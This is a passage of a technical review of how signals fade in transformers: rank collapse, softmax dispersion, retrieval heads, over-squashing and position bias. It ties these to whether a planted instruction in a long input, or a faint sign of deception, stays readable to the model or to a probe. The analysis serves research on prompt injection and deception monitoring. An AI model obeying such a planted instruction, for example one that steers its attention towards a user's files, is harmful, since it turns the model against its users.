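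A signal can stay readable even when token vectors crowd together in this way. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a probe that reads the second coordinate can easily separate them. High similarity may mean only that the tokens share a large common component.

Dovonon and colleagues found that models differ in how token similarity changes with depth. In four image models trained on ImageNet, tokens became more alike in later layers. In a small model trained on CIFAR-100, they became less alike, and in a variant of BERT trained on a large text collection, similarity rose and fell.

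They also measured how each part of a layer affects effective rank, which counts the directions the tokens occupy but gives less weight to minor ones. In the BERT variant, attention lowered the effective rank by 5.9, the MLPs lowered it by 6.5, and normalisation raised it by 6.1. The ImageNet models showed the same pattern. This is nearly the reverse of the roles that Dong and colleagues gave to MLPs and normalisation, although the MLPs in the CIFAR-100 model raised the effective rank by 5.2. The increase from normalisation doesn't contradict rank-neutrality, because normalisation can spread the tokens more evenly across the directions they already occupy without adding new ones.

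Some trained models partly collapse. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 Medium design on Wikipedia text and plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in several layers. In each of these layers, the similarities peaked sharply at 1, the most common value, so many tokens pointed in the same direction while others did not. An image model trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar peak. This looks more like the groups in the particle simulations than like full agreement. But they trained the language model themselves on one modest dataset, so the peak may not appear in the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

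They then changed the attention mechanism so that each layer's scores included a running average of the scores from earlier layers. They also changed the balance between the residual connection and attention's output. The peak disappeared, and the model predicted text better, with perplexity falling from 20.85 to 19.61.

In another experiment, Masumura and Taki trained small image models without residual connections. With standard attention, accuracy on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 fell from 64% at two layers to 49% at eight and 10% at twelve, which is no better than guessing. With the modified attention, accuracy reached 86% at four layers but also fell to 10% at twelve. Training evidently did not compensate for the missing residual connections, although collapse is hard to separate from other difficulties in training such networks.

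### When training ends in collapse

A complete transformer can also collapse during training. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer language model with 180 million parameters that normalised after each residual addition, as the original transformer did. The model trained stably for 40,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0006, but with a rate of 0.0008 its tokens became nearly identical around step 2,644.

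Wang and colleagues traced the problem partly to the model's initial state. With random weights, causal attention is close to a plain average over all earlier tokens. They measured token similarity as the share of the tokens' total squared length that comes from their mean. By their approximate formula, when this share is 0.5 and the input has 2,048 tokens, one attention step raises it by about 0.026. An MLP lowers it by at most 0.011. When they subtracted the plain average from the attention weights, most of the growth in similarity disappeared.

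Models that normalise before attention, such as GPT and LLaMA models, have some protection against full agreement. Their token vectors grow as each layer adds to them, while the input to each attention step stays a standard size. At initialisation, attention's relative contribution therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth. In the original transformer design, normalisation shrinks the vectors back after every addition, so attention contributes equally in every layer.

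Once the tokens had become alike, the training signal no longer reached the layers that needed to change. The vectors grew longer before each normalisation, which weakened the gradient passing back through it. If each step back kept 80% of the gradient, about a millionth would remain after 60 steps. In the collapsing run, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude within a few updates.

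The collapsed models ended up with about the same loss as a predictor based only on how often each word-piece occurs. Developers would notice such a poor result, so a released model has almost certainly avoided this kind of complete collapse. Milder reductions in diversity might be less obvious.

*Force without transmission* by Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tests how weak a residual connection must be before a model collapses. They trained language models of 12 and 24 layers, with 9 to 11 million parameters and normalisation before attention. After 1,500 steps, they gradually reduced the strength of the residual connection from 1 to 0.02. The models were still healthy at a strength of 0.1 and collapsed only at 0.02 to 0.03. Their weights could adjust while the connection weakened, so cutting it suddenly in a trained model might do more damage.

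No added penalty on collapse repaired these models while the residual connection stayed weak. The query and key weights received almost no gradient because, when all tokens are identical, changing the attention weights doesn't change the average and so cannot reduce the loss. Gradually restoring the residual connection to full strength let all 18 models recover their rank, but they still predicted text worse than healthy models when the experiment ended.

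A short burst of very high learning rate also collapsed the rank in models with intact residual connections. After a burst at 16 times the normal rate, all eight models recovered without treatment. A model's ability to recover seems to depend on whether gradients still reach its attention weights.

### When similarity helps

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found that models can improve as their tokens become more alike. They replaced some attention matrices $A$ with $I-A$, so that a head uses each token's difference from its average instead of the average itself. In the eigenvalue analysis, each layer then multiplies a pattern by $1+\lambda_V(1-\lambda_A)$. Agreement has $\lambda_A=1$, so these heads leave it unchanged. The model can learn to shrink or amplify differences through the sign of $\lambda_V$. With $\lambda_A=0.1$,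 differences shrink to 0.55 times their size when $\lambda_V=-0.5$ and grow to 1.45 times their size when $\lambda_V=0.5$.

Zhang and Papyan tested language models with up to 1.45 billion parameters. In the largest, replacing every head lowered the prediction loss from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. The tokens of each text occupied fewer directions, but tokens with different next tokens became easier to tell apart. In an image classifier, replacing three of the twelve heads in each layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.5% to 82.7%. All the tokens of an image share one label, so making them more alike need not remove information the classifier uses.

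The improvements suggest that it matters more which differences a model removes than how many. Training to predict text rewards the model for keeping tokens distinct when they lead to different continuations. A planted instruction can change what the model should write next, so training rewards preserving it. Training rewards preserving a faint sign of deception less if the reply would continue with the same words without it.

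## How much weight one token can hold in a long input

A planted instruction can stay distinct from every other token in every layer and still have almost no effect on them. Its effect depends on the attention weight it receives, and a head's weights sum to 1 regardless of the number of tokens. Dispersion occurs when every weight falls towards zero as the input grows. Rank collapse builds up over many layers, but dispersion can happen in a single layer, so a shallow model is as exposed to it as a deep one.

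### A ceiling on every weight

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dispersion must happen whenever attention scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose that $n$ tokens have scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ between $m$ and $M$, so that the logit spread is at most $\delta=M-m$. Softmax can include a temperature $\theta$, which divides every score before exponentiation. Ordinary attention has $\theta=1$. The weight of token $k$ is

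$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\theta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{z_j/\theta}}.$$

The numerator is at most $e^{M/\theta}$. The denominator has $n$ terms, each at least $e^{m/\theta}$. Therefore

$$\alpha_k\le\frac{e^{M/\theta}}{n\,e^{m/\theta}}=\frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{n}.$$

At temperature 1, every token's weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^\delta/n$. If the spread $\delta$ stays fixed while the input grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

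This matters because attention scores cannot keep growing with input length in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, as the main theorem of Veličković and colleagues shows. Such a model has finitely many starting vectors, so they lie in a bounded region. An MLP is continuous, so it maps that region into another bounded one. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the convex hull of the vectors being averaged. After a fixed number of layers, the queries, keys and scores therefore all have bounds that do not depend on input length. For any $\varepsilon>0$, every weight in a head is below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$.

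The theorem still holds with residual connections, because the sum of two bounded vectors is also bounded. It does not cover heads that see only a fixed window of recent tokens, since their $n$ stops growing, or position schemes that subtract more and more from a token's score as its distance increases. Such schemes can keep the weights on nearby tokens high, but they lower the weights on distant ones.

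The length at which trouble begins depends on the spread, and the theorem does not specify it. Adding 2.3 to the spread allows an input ten times as long with the same ceiling on one token's weight. Veličković and colleagues measured the spreads of attention heads in two of Google's open models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the spreads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, averaging 5.69. In Gemma 7B, they ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, averaging 5.82.

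### The best case for one token

A token gets the most weight when it has the highest score and all the others are tied for the lowest. If its lead over them is $s$, its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^s}{e^s+n-1}.$$

| Tokens in the input | Weight at Gemma 2B's average spread (5.69) | Weight at its largest spread (14.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 99.996% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
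| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

To hold half the weight, a token needs a lead of $\ln(n-1)$, which is 11.5 for 100,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. An average head in Gemma 2B falls well short of this, but its sharpest head exceeds it. Since a layer adds up its heads' outputs, a few sharp heads can pass on a signal that the others dilute.

These weights are upper limits, because the spread does not show how many tokens score close to the top. If 100 other tokens match the query exactly as well as the planted one, the planted token's weight is only 1%, even if all 101 have a lead of 14.78 over the rest. But a signal may occupy several tokens. If each token in a fifteen-token instruction has a lead of 5.69 over 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the instruction holds 4% of the weight in total.

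A small weight may also be enough. Suppose the signal has size 1 and every token has independent noise in the same coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a head weights 100,000 tokens equally, the signal contributes 0.00001 to the average, far below the noise of about 0.0003. With a lead of 5.69, the signal contributes 0.003, which is nine times the noise, and later parts of the model could amplify it. Rounding could still erase this contribution if the coordinate already held a much larger value.

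A model could avoid dispersion up to longer input lengths by learning a larger spread between its attention scores. Normalisation fixes the lengths of the token vectors, so the scores can grow only if the query and key matrices stretch those vectors more. Veličković and colleagues suggest that training does little to widen the spread once a head is sharp enough. If the right token already has 99% of the weight, lowering the other scores further hardly changes the output.

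The spread may therefore settle near what the training inputs require. A lead of 4.9 gives one token 90% of the weight in an input of 16 tokens, but only 0.8% in an input of 16,384.

### Finding the largest of many items

Veličković and colleagues tested this kind of failure with a small network that had one attention head between two MLPs. Its input was a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The network had to report the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and then ran it on much larger sets.

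| Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 512 | 70.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

At the largest size, the network did little better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The head attended sharply to the largest item in small sets, but its attention spread more evenly as the sets grew. The researchers saw a similar loss of sharpness in the first block of Gemma 2B when they asked the model for the maximum of longer and longer sequences.

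The task also becomes harder because the highest priorities get closer together as the number of items grows, which is unrelated to softmax. The average gap between the highest and second-highest priorities is 0.06 with 16 random priorities and 0.00006 with 16,384. A head whose scores vary smoothly with priority will therefore give many items nearly the same score, which is much worse than the best case. A planted instruction may be far more distinctive than the largest of 16,384 random numbers, so these accuracies do not predict how soon a model would lose the instruction.

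Dispersion guarantees some errors at finite precision. If one item of class $a$ is followed by enough copies of an item of class $b$, the weight on the first item becomes too small to change the sum, and the head's output is identical to its output for a set containing only $b$. The network must then give both sets the same answer, although their maxima differ.

### What a long input does to the tokens as a group

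Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a related effect called rank collapse in width, where "width" means the number of tokens. They analysed an attention layer with random weights, as before training, and input tokens at right angles to one another. Each attention weight is then $1/n$ plus a random deviation, so the attention matrix is a plain average plus noise:

$$A=\frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top+A^\perp.$$

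A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. The plain average has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 1. Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the singular values of $A^\perp$, the remainder after subtracting the plain average from the attention matrix, shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. So as the input grows, the part of the output that all tokens share dominates every other pattern.

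The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For the matrix of dot products between output tokens, the stable rank tends to 1 as the input gets longer.

After one layer the tokens can still be far apart, although Nait Saada and colleagues describe the stable rank tending to 1 as the tokens converging to a single point. If the random deviations are typically as large as $1/n$, each output token is the sum of a shared average and a private part of about the same length. The cosine similarity between any two tokens is then about 0.5, however long the input is. The stable rank still tends to 1 because the shared parts all lie along one direction, while the private parts are spread over many.

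A second layer with new random weights does bring the tokens together. It leaves the shared part unchanged but averages the private parts, which shrink to about $1/\sqrt n$ of the shared part's length, or 1% for 10,000 tokens. In this random model, tokens collapse in fewer layers when the input is longer.

The stable rank fell with depth even when Nait Saada and colleagues replaced the attention matrix with the identity, so that no token read from any other. The random value matrices in every layer still stretched some directions more than others.

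In untrained models of the BERT family, the stable rank also fell as inputs grew. In separate tests of attention layers, adding residual connections and normalisation did not prevent the fall. Subtracting $1/n$ from every attention weight prevented it, and the stable rank then grew in proportion to input length. The same subtraction removed most of the growth in token similarity in the collapsing 48-layer model. It cannot help a head whose weights are exactly equal, because it would reduce them all to zero. The most important difference between these random heads and trained ones is that training can give a single token a large lead over the others.

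Dispersion in one layer can cause dispersion in the next. Veličković and colleagues consider full attention without residual connections. If every head in a layer divides its weight evenly among the tokens, all the tokens become equal, so the next layer's scores have zero spread. With a residual connection or a causal mask, the tokens remain different, and later query and key matrices can increase the spread of the scores again.

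### Ways to keep attention sharp

Lowering the temperature multiplies every lead. At $\theta=0.5$, a lead of 5.69 has the effect of 11.38, which raises the best-case weight among 100,000 tokens from 0.3% to 47%. Setting $\theta=0$ would give all the weight to the highest-scoring token. That is harmful when it is the wrong token, which becomes more likely as the number of tokens grows.

Veličković and colleagues therefore proposed an adaptive temperature, which falls when a head's weights are widely spread. Applying it to the trained maximum-finding network raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. It helped more when a model could learn to use it. Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with adaptive temperature on thirty algorithmic tasks, did better than the ordinary version on nearly all of them. The researchers call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem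 still applies to it.

To keep its weight as the input gets longer, a token needs a lead in score that grows with the logarithm of the input length. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) first let a model learn a separate score multiplier for each input length, and the learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies every score by $c\log n$, where $n$ is the input length and each head learns its own $c$. A token whose original score is higher than each of the others by $s$ then gets $n^{cs}$ times the weight of each, instead of $e^s$ times.

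Under Scalable-Softmax, if the top token's score exceeds the second-highest by more than $1/c$, its weight approaches 1 as the input grows. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than $1/c$, every weight goes to zero. With $c=0.43$, the threshold is about 2.3. Among 100,000 tokens, a token that leads the rest by 5 gets 0.15% of the weight under ordinary softmax and more than 99.99% under Scalable-Softmax.

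Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The model with Scalable-Softmax retrieved it reasonably well at about ten times the training length, whereas the standard model failed beyond short inputs. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of dispersion, because Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 before the test without retraining, which made the standard model worse even on short inputs. Models that switched to Scalable-Softmax after or late in training did better than the standard model but much worse than the one that used it from the start.

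Another remedy lets a head give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. The entmax family of functions replaces softmax with

$$\alpha_i=\big[(a-1)z_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(a-1)},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to 1. Softmax is the limit as $a$ approaches 1. For $a=2$, a token that leads all others by at least 1 receives the whole weight, and adding a million more low-scoring tokens changes nothing. For $a=1.5$, the required lead is 2.

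Exact zeros can also delete a rare signal. In the earlier three-token example, where the scores were 2, 1 and 1, softmax gave the token with the signal a weight of 0.212. Entmax with $a=2$ would give it a weight of zero, so that head would pass on none of the signal.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, combined entmax with a learned scaling that lets each head sharpen or soften its attention as the input grows. They trained small models on 64-token sequences to look up values stored under keys, then tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times as long.

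| Attention | 64 times training length | 256 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Entmax, fixed scale | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Entmax, learned scaling | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Softmax did well until the input was very long, as we would expect if its heads had learned a large lead. Fixed entmax did worse than softmax at 64 and 256 times the training length. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute such failures to sparsity that does not adapt. If scores are random and normally distributed, their expected range grows with the number of tokens, so a fixed threshold can exclude too many tokens. Keeping only the 32 highest scores did even worse, with 6.2% accuracy at four times the training length. No method could sort sequences eight times the training length.

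In another experiment, language models with 420 million parameters trained on 2,048-token texts had to find a fact hidden in longer ones. On the easier version of the test, at 16,000 tokens, models using entmax with learned scaling found it 97.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Scalable-Softmax and 0.8% for softmax. On a harder version at 8,000 tokens, the best method succeeded only 25.4% of the time.

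Dispersion alone may not explain why softmax failed so abruptly. Its accuracy on the easier test fell from 94.2% at 4,000 tokens to 11.4% at 8,000. If the scores are otherwise similar, doubling the input cuts a token's weight by at most half. Either the answer depends on that weight exceeding some threshold, or something else also went wrong beyond the training length.

Large models already use another form of sparse attention, mainly to reduce computation. *CypherTurn* (2026) describes it in DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. DeepSeek's version limits each query to a selected set of tokens, and its output quality is comparable to that of its predecessor, which used full attention. If a head averages over 2,000 selected tokens, a lead of 5.69 can give one of them 13% of the weight, compared with 0.3% if it averages over 100,000. But a signal that the selection step leaves out gets no weight.

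### Heads that copy from the input

Trained models contain attention heads that find particular tokens in long texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) located these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* using needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model must answer a question from one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. One hidden sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

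Each head's retrieval score was the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head copied. A head counted as copying a token if, while the model was writing that token in its answer, the head's largest attention weight was on the same token in the hidden sentence. In models from four families, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

Wu, Wang and colleagues then disabled heads to see which ones the models needed. Disabling about 50 of the top retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently, but its answer was made up. When only some of the retrieval heads were disabled, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park.

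Disabling the same heads also hurt a model's performance on more ordinary tasks. Its scores on questions about recent news articles fell by up to 23.1%, and it got worse at step-by-step reasoning, which requires referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. Disabling the heads made little difference when the model could answer directly from what it had learned in training.

Models trained on short texts already had retrieval heads. After developers adapted these models to long inputs, they used largely the same heads, so models do not need to learn a new retrieval mechanism for each length. The results fit the calculation that a few sharp heads can be enough. However, the retrieval score does not measure sharpness directly, because a token can receive a head's largest weight even if that weight is only 1%.

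Retrieval heads sometimes failed even with no heads disabled. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, an attention sink. In other errors, they attended to the wrong passage. Sharper attention alone would not have corrected those errors, and might have put even more weight on the wrong passage.

The copying test may also miss some of the heads involved. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a head can find relevant text by its meaning even when the model doesn't repeat its words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads that retrieve text change from one generated token to the next. Disabling the heads active at a given step severely harmed performance, and other heads could not replace them.

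### Finding one sentence in a million tokens

Ordinary needle tests make retrieval easier because the question often shares words with the hidden sentence, so a head can score that sentence far above the others by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes these shared words. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model must use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

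GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models fell below half their short-text scores. The models could usually make the connection in a short text, so missing knowledge does not explain the drop. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the relevant sentence is harder for attention to find in a long text when no words match. In the earlier formula, a match in meaning may give a smaller lead than a match in wording.

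Smaller open models still have this difficulty. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Adjusting the model's position encoding based on the question raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the adjusted model still lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths.

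Competition from similar text matters as well as length. *UNREAL* (2026) added passages to NoLiMa questions while keeping the one that contained the answer. Passages that a search system had judged relevant to the question lowered benchmark scores more than the same number of random ones. We would expect this from softmax, because a token with a high attention score takes much more weight from the right answer than a token with a low one.

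The strongest models have quickly become better at finding facts in long inputs. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. OpenAI's eight-needle test, a more recent standard, places eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison said OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

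These scores are compatible with the dispersion theorem, which guarantees failure only at some length that may be far beyond any input people use. A lead of 13.8 gives one token half the weight among a million, and the sharpest head in Gemma 2B, a much smaller and older model, had a larger spread than that. Dispersion is therefore no reason to expect current frontier models to lose a single fact in a long document.

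The eight-needle test specifies what the model should look for, however, whereas a planted instruction or a sign of deception has to attract attention without a question that points to it. Accurate retrieval also doesn't guarantee that a model understands a long text as a whole. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.0%, or 66.7% when it reasoned step by step. *XL-DocBench* (2026) found that, for very long documents, a system that first searched for relevant pages could beat models that read everything at once, but the search could also hurt performance by missing a necessary page or adding distracting ones.

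Coding agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, often do well with much shorter inputs. *You don't need long context* (2026) limited how much text GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 could hold and had them compress their earlier work whenever they approached the limit. On the benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, a limit of 48,000 tokens raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. On another benchmark, the best settings raised it by more than 4 points for both models, though the tightest limit, 16,000 tokens, slightly reduced Claude's accuracy.

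Compression reduces the number of tokens that compete for attention, but it can remove a rare signal before any attention head can read it. OpenAI notes that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed, so it gave GPT-6 Astra a way to search the original text of earlier work. The search can recover a missing detail only if something prompts the model to look for it.

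## Which positions keep their influence

Even if a sharp head attends to a rare token, the token's content still has to reach the last position, where the model predicts the next token. A causal mask lets information move only forwards, so the number of routes the content can take depends on the token's position.

### More routes from the start

A route through $L$ layers is a list of positions that never moves backwards. In each layer, the information either stays where it is or passes to a later token that attends to it. The number of routes from token $i$ to token $n$ is

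$$\binom{L-1+n-i}{L-1}.$$

In a three-layer model processing a five-token text, the first token has 15 routes to the last position. The second has 10, the third 6, the fourth 3 and the last 1.

A route contributes little if the attention weights along it are small. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token text attends equally to itself and every earlier token, with no residual connections. After one layer, every token has a 0.1% share of the last token's vector. After two layers, the first token has 0.75%, the 500th has 0.07% and the last has 0.0001%. Influence shifts towards the earliest tokens, as in the three-agent causal example.

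Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) turned this counting into a bound on over-squashing, the loss of the final vector's sensitivity to a particular input token because of how the model routes information. Sensitivity here means how much the final vector $y_n$ changes when token $i$'s starting vector $x_i$ changes slightly. Their bound is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\|\le C\,\Big[\big(\tfrac1\beta A_L+I\big)\cdots\big(\tfrac1\beta A_1+I\big)\Big]_{n,i}.$$

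$A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, $I$ represents the residual connection, and $\beta$ represents the effect of normalisation. $C$ includes the maximum amount by which the MLPs can stretch a difference. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over all routes from $i$ to $n$, each weighted by the attention along it.

The derivation treats normalisation as a constant and the attention weights as fixed, so changing a token doesn't change what any head attends to. Barbero and colleagues say that dropping these assumptions would complicate the formula without changing its main lessons, which are that a token's position and the attention it receives both matter. But a planted instruction might affect the output mainly by redirecting attention, for example towards the user's files, and the formula doesn't count that effect. The formula also gives only an upper limit on a token's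 effect, so having many routes makes a large effect possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Barbero and colleagues also worked out what happens in an extremely deep model that uses the same attention matrix in every layer. They chose the constants so that each layer's contribution becomes $\tfrac12(A+I)$, the same slowed averaging as in the earlier residual-connection example. If every token after the first attends to at least two tokens, the bound goes to zero for all tokens except the first. But the constants are artificial, since the final normalisation has to divide the vectors by 4 for every layer. They present this as a limiting case that many mechanisms prevent in practice.

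### One zero among three hundred ones

The bound was part of an attempt to explain why Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model in 2024, made mistakes on trivial tasks. Barbero and colleagues gave the model a row of ones with a single 0 at one end and asked which digit was at that end. It did considerably better when the 0 came first. When the 0 came last, the model began to answer 1 once the row had about 300 digits.

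Adding a hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1" helped, as did replacing the constant row with alternating ones and zeros. The hint's success suggests that the model still contained information about the 0 but was failing to use it. However, in a row that contains only ones and zeros, the hint itself also points to the right answer.

The bound fits the first position's advantage, but it isn't the only explanation. Three hundred nearly identical 1s also draw attention away from the 0, as in the account of dispersion, and make 1 the obvious continuation. The test provides little evidence about current models, which can retrieve one of several similar passages from hundreds of thousands of tokens.

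Averaging also loses counts, because it preserves proportions but not totals. Without a causal mask or any information about position, a transformer gives the 1 in "10" the same vector as each 1 in "1100", since half the digits are ones in both. Causal masks and position encodings make counting possible in principle, but when Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up a sequence of about a hundred or more ones, it often answered 100 whatever the true total.

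### Two texts that round to the same vector

Representational collapse occurs when the final-token vectors of two different inputs become too close to tell apart at the model's numerical precision. A single coordinate is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the first $n-1$ tokens of a text have the value 0 and the last has the value 1. A second text is the same, except that it repeats the last token. With equal attention weights, the final token's average is $1/n$ in the first text and $2/(n+1)$ in the second. The residual connection adds the token's old value of 1 in both cases, so the results are

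$$1+\frac1n\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

For $n=50$, these are 1.020 and 1.039. In bf16, both round to 1 once $n$ exceeds 510, so this coordinate no longer distinguishes the texts.

The general proof has the same structure. The two final tokens are identical, so their old values cancel when we subtract one vector from the other. One extra token changes the attention weights by an amount that shrinks to zero as the text grows. The final vectors are therefore almost equal after the first layer, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

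This requires information about position to fade with distance. Barbero and colleagues took that condition from a claim about RoPE, a common position encoding that rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. They acknowledge that the claim does not always hold. They also tested a single untrained attention layer with four position schemes, including RoPE and no encoding, and the vectors converged at similar sequence lengths under all four.

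They then measured the effect in the trained model Gemma 7B, using pairs of prompts that asked it to count a row of ones. One row in each pair was a digit longer than the other. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final-layer vectors was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the rows contained random digits. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

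These pairs are close to a worst case. An extra 1 in a row of ones barely changes the average, whereas an instruction planted in a financial report adds content found nowhere else in the input. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of addition, so it gives no length at which the instruction would disappear.

### Exact recovery and finite precision

Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem, mentioned earlier, seems to contradict all this, since two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. The network's components are so smooth that this function is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The first case is impossible because the vectors differ when a head is set so that the last position attends almost entirely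 to the first token where the prompts differ.

Random initial weights therefore avoid the exceptional set with probability 1. A training step almost never maps a region of weight space that has volume to a set that has none, so the model remains outside the exceptional set after any finite number of steps.

The theorem rules out a distance of exactly zero but sets no minimum distance. The pairs in the representational collapse theorem get closer without coinciding in exact arithmetic, so both theorems can be true of the same model. Whether a computer can recover the input depends on how the distance compares with the rounding error. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their recovery algorithm still finds the right token if the error in each vector is less than half the smallest gap between the vectors that different tokens would produce at that position.

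They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and code, which gave about 5 billion pairs to compare. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary and compared all the results. None of the more than 343 billion pairs per model collided.

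They also found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits. But representational collapse comes from rounding the token vectors. Rounding the weights just produces a slightly different network, which can still compute those vectors at higher precision.

These tests don't show what happens to a rare signal. Prompts from different documents differ almost everywhere, so their vectors could be far apart for many reasons. In the second test, the new token was at the last position, where the residual connection carries it forward directly. A test for rare signals would change only a few tokens in the middle of a long text.

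The recovery experiments are similarly limited because the algorithm identifies each token from the vector at that token's own position, where its content is strongest. Working from left to right, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only for real inputs, not for arbitrary vectors, because components such as normalisation can map several vectors to one.

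Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is right in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer, a probe on the final vector could also fail because the signal's effect there is smaller than the rounding error.

### From collapse onto the first token to a U-shape

Models often find a fact more easily near the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for its causes in the mask and the position encoding. They represented each mask as a graph and tracked the product of the attention matrices, which gives each input token's share in every later vector.

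Without residual connections or MLPs, a causal mask leads to the collapse described earlier, in which the first token ends up with all the influence. The same happens more slowly if each token sees only a fixed window of recent tokens. A prefix mask lets all tokens see a block at the start, whose tokens also see one another. The block as a whole then ends up with all the influence, and each of its tokens keeps a share above some fixed minimum.

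Position encodings work against this drift. ALiBi, for example, lowers a token's score by $m$ for each position separating it from the token that attends to it, so a single layer favours recent tokens. More distant tokens have more routes, however, and the number of routes grows quickly with depth. If content has no effect on the scores, the share of a token $x$ positions back is proportional to

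$$\binom{L-1+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

which is largest at about $x=(L-1)/(e^m-1)$. With $m=0.1$, the favoured token is about 295 positions back in a 32-layer stack and about 903 back in a 96-layer stack.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label among eight labelled items. Adding layers strengthened the preference for early items. A U-shaped preference appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last items, which suggests that training data contributes to the same pattern in larger models.

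Trained models do not collapse onto the first token, even when they have many layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to the missing residual connections. They replace each attention matrix with

$$R_t=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA_t,$$

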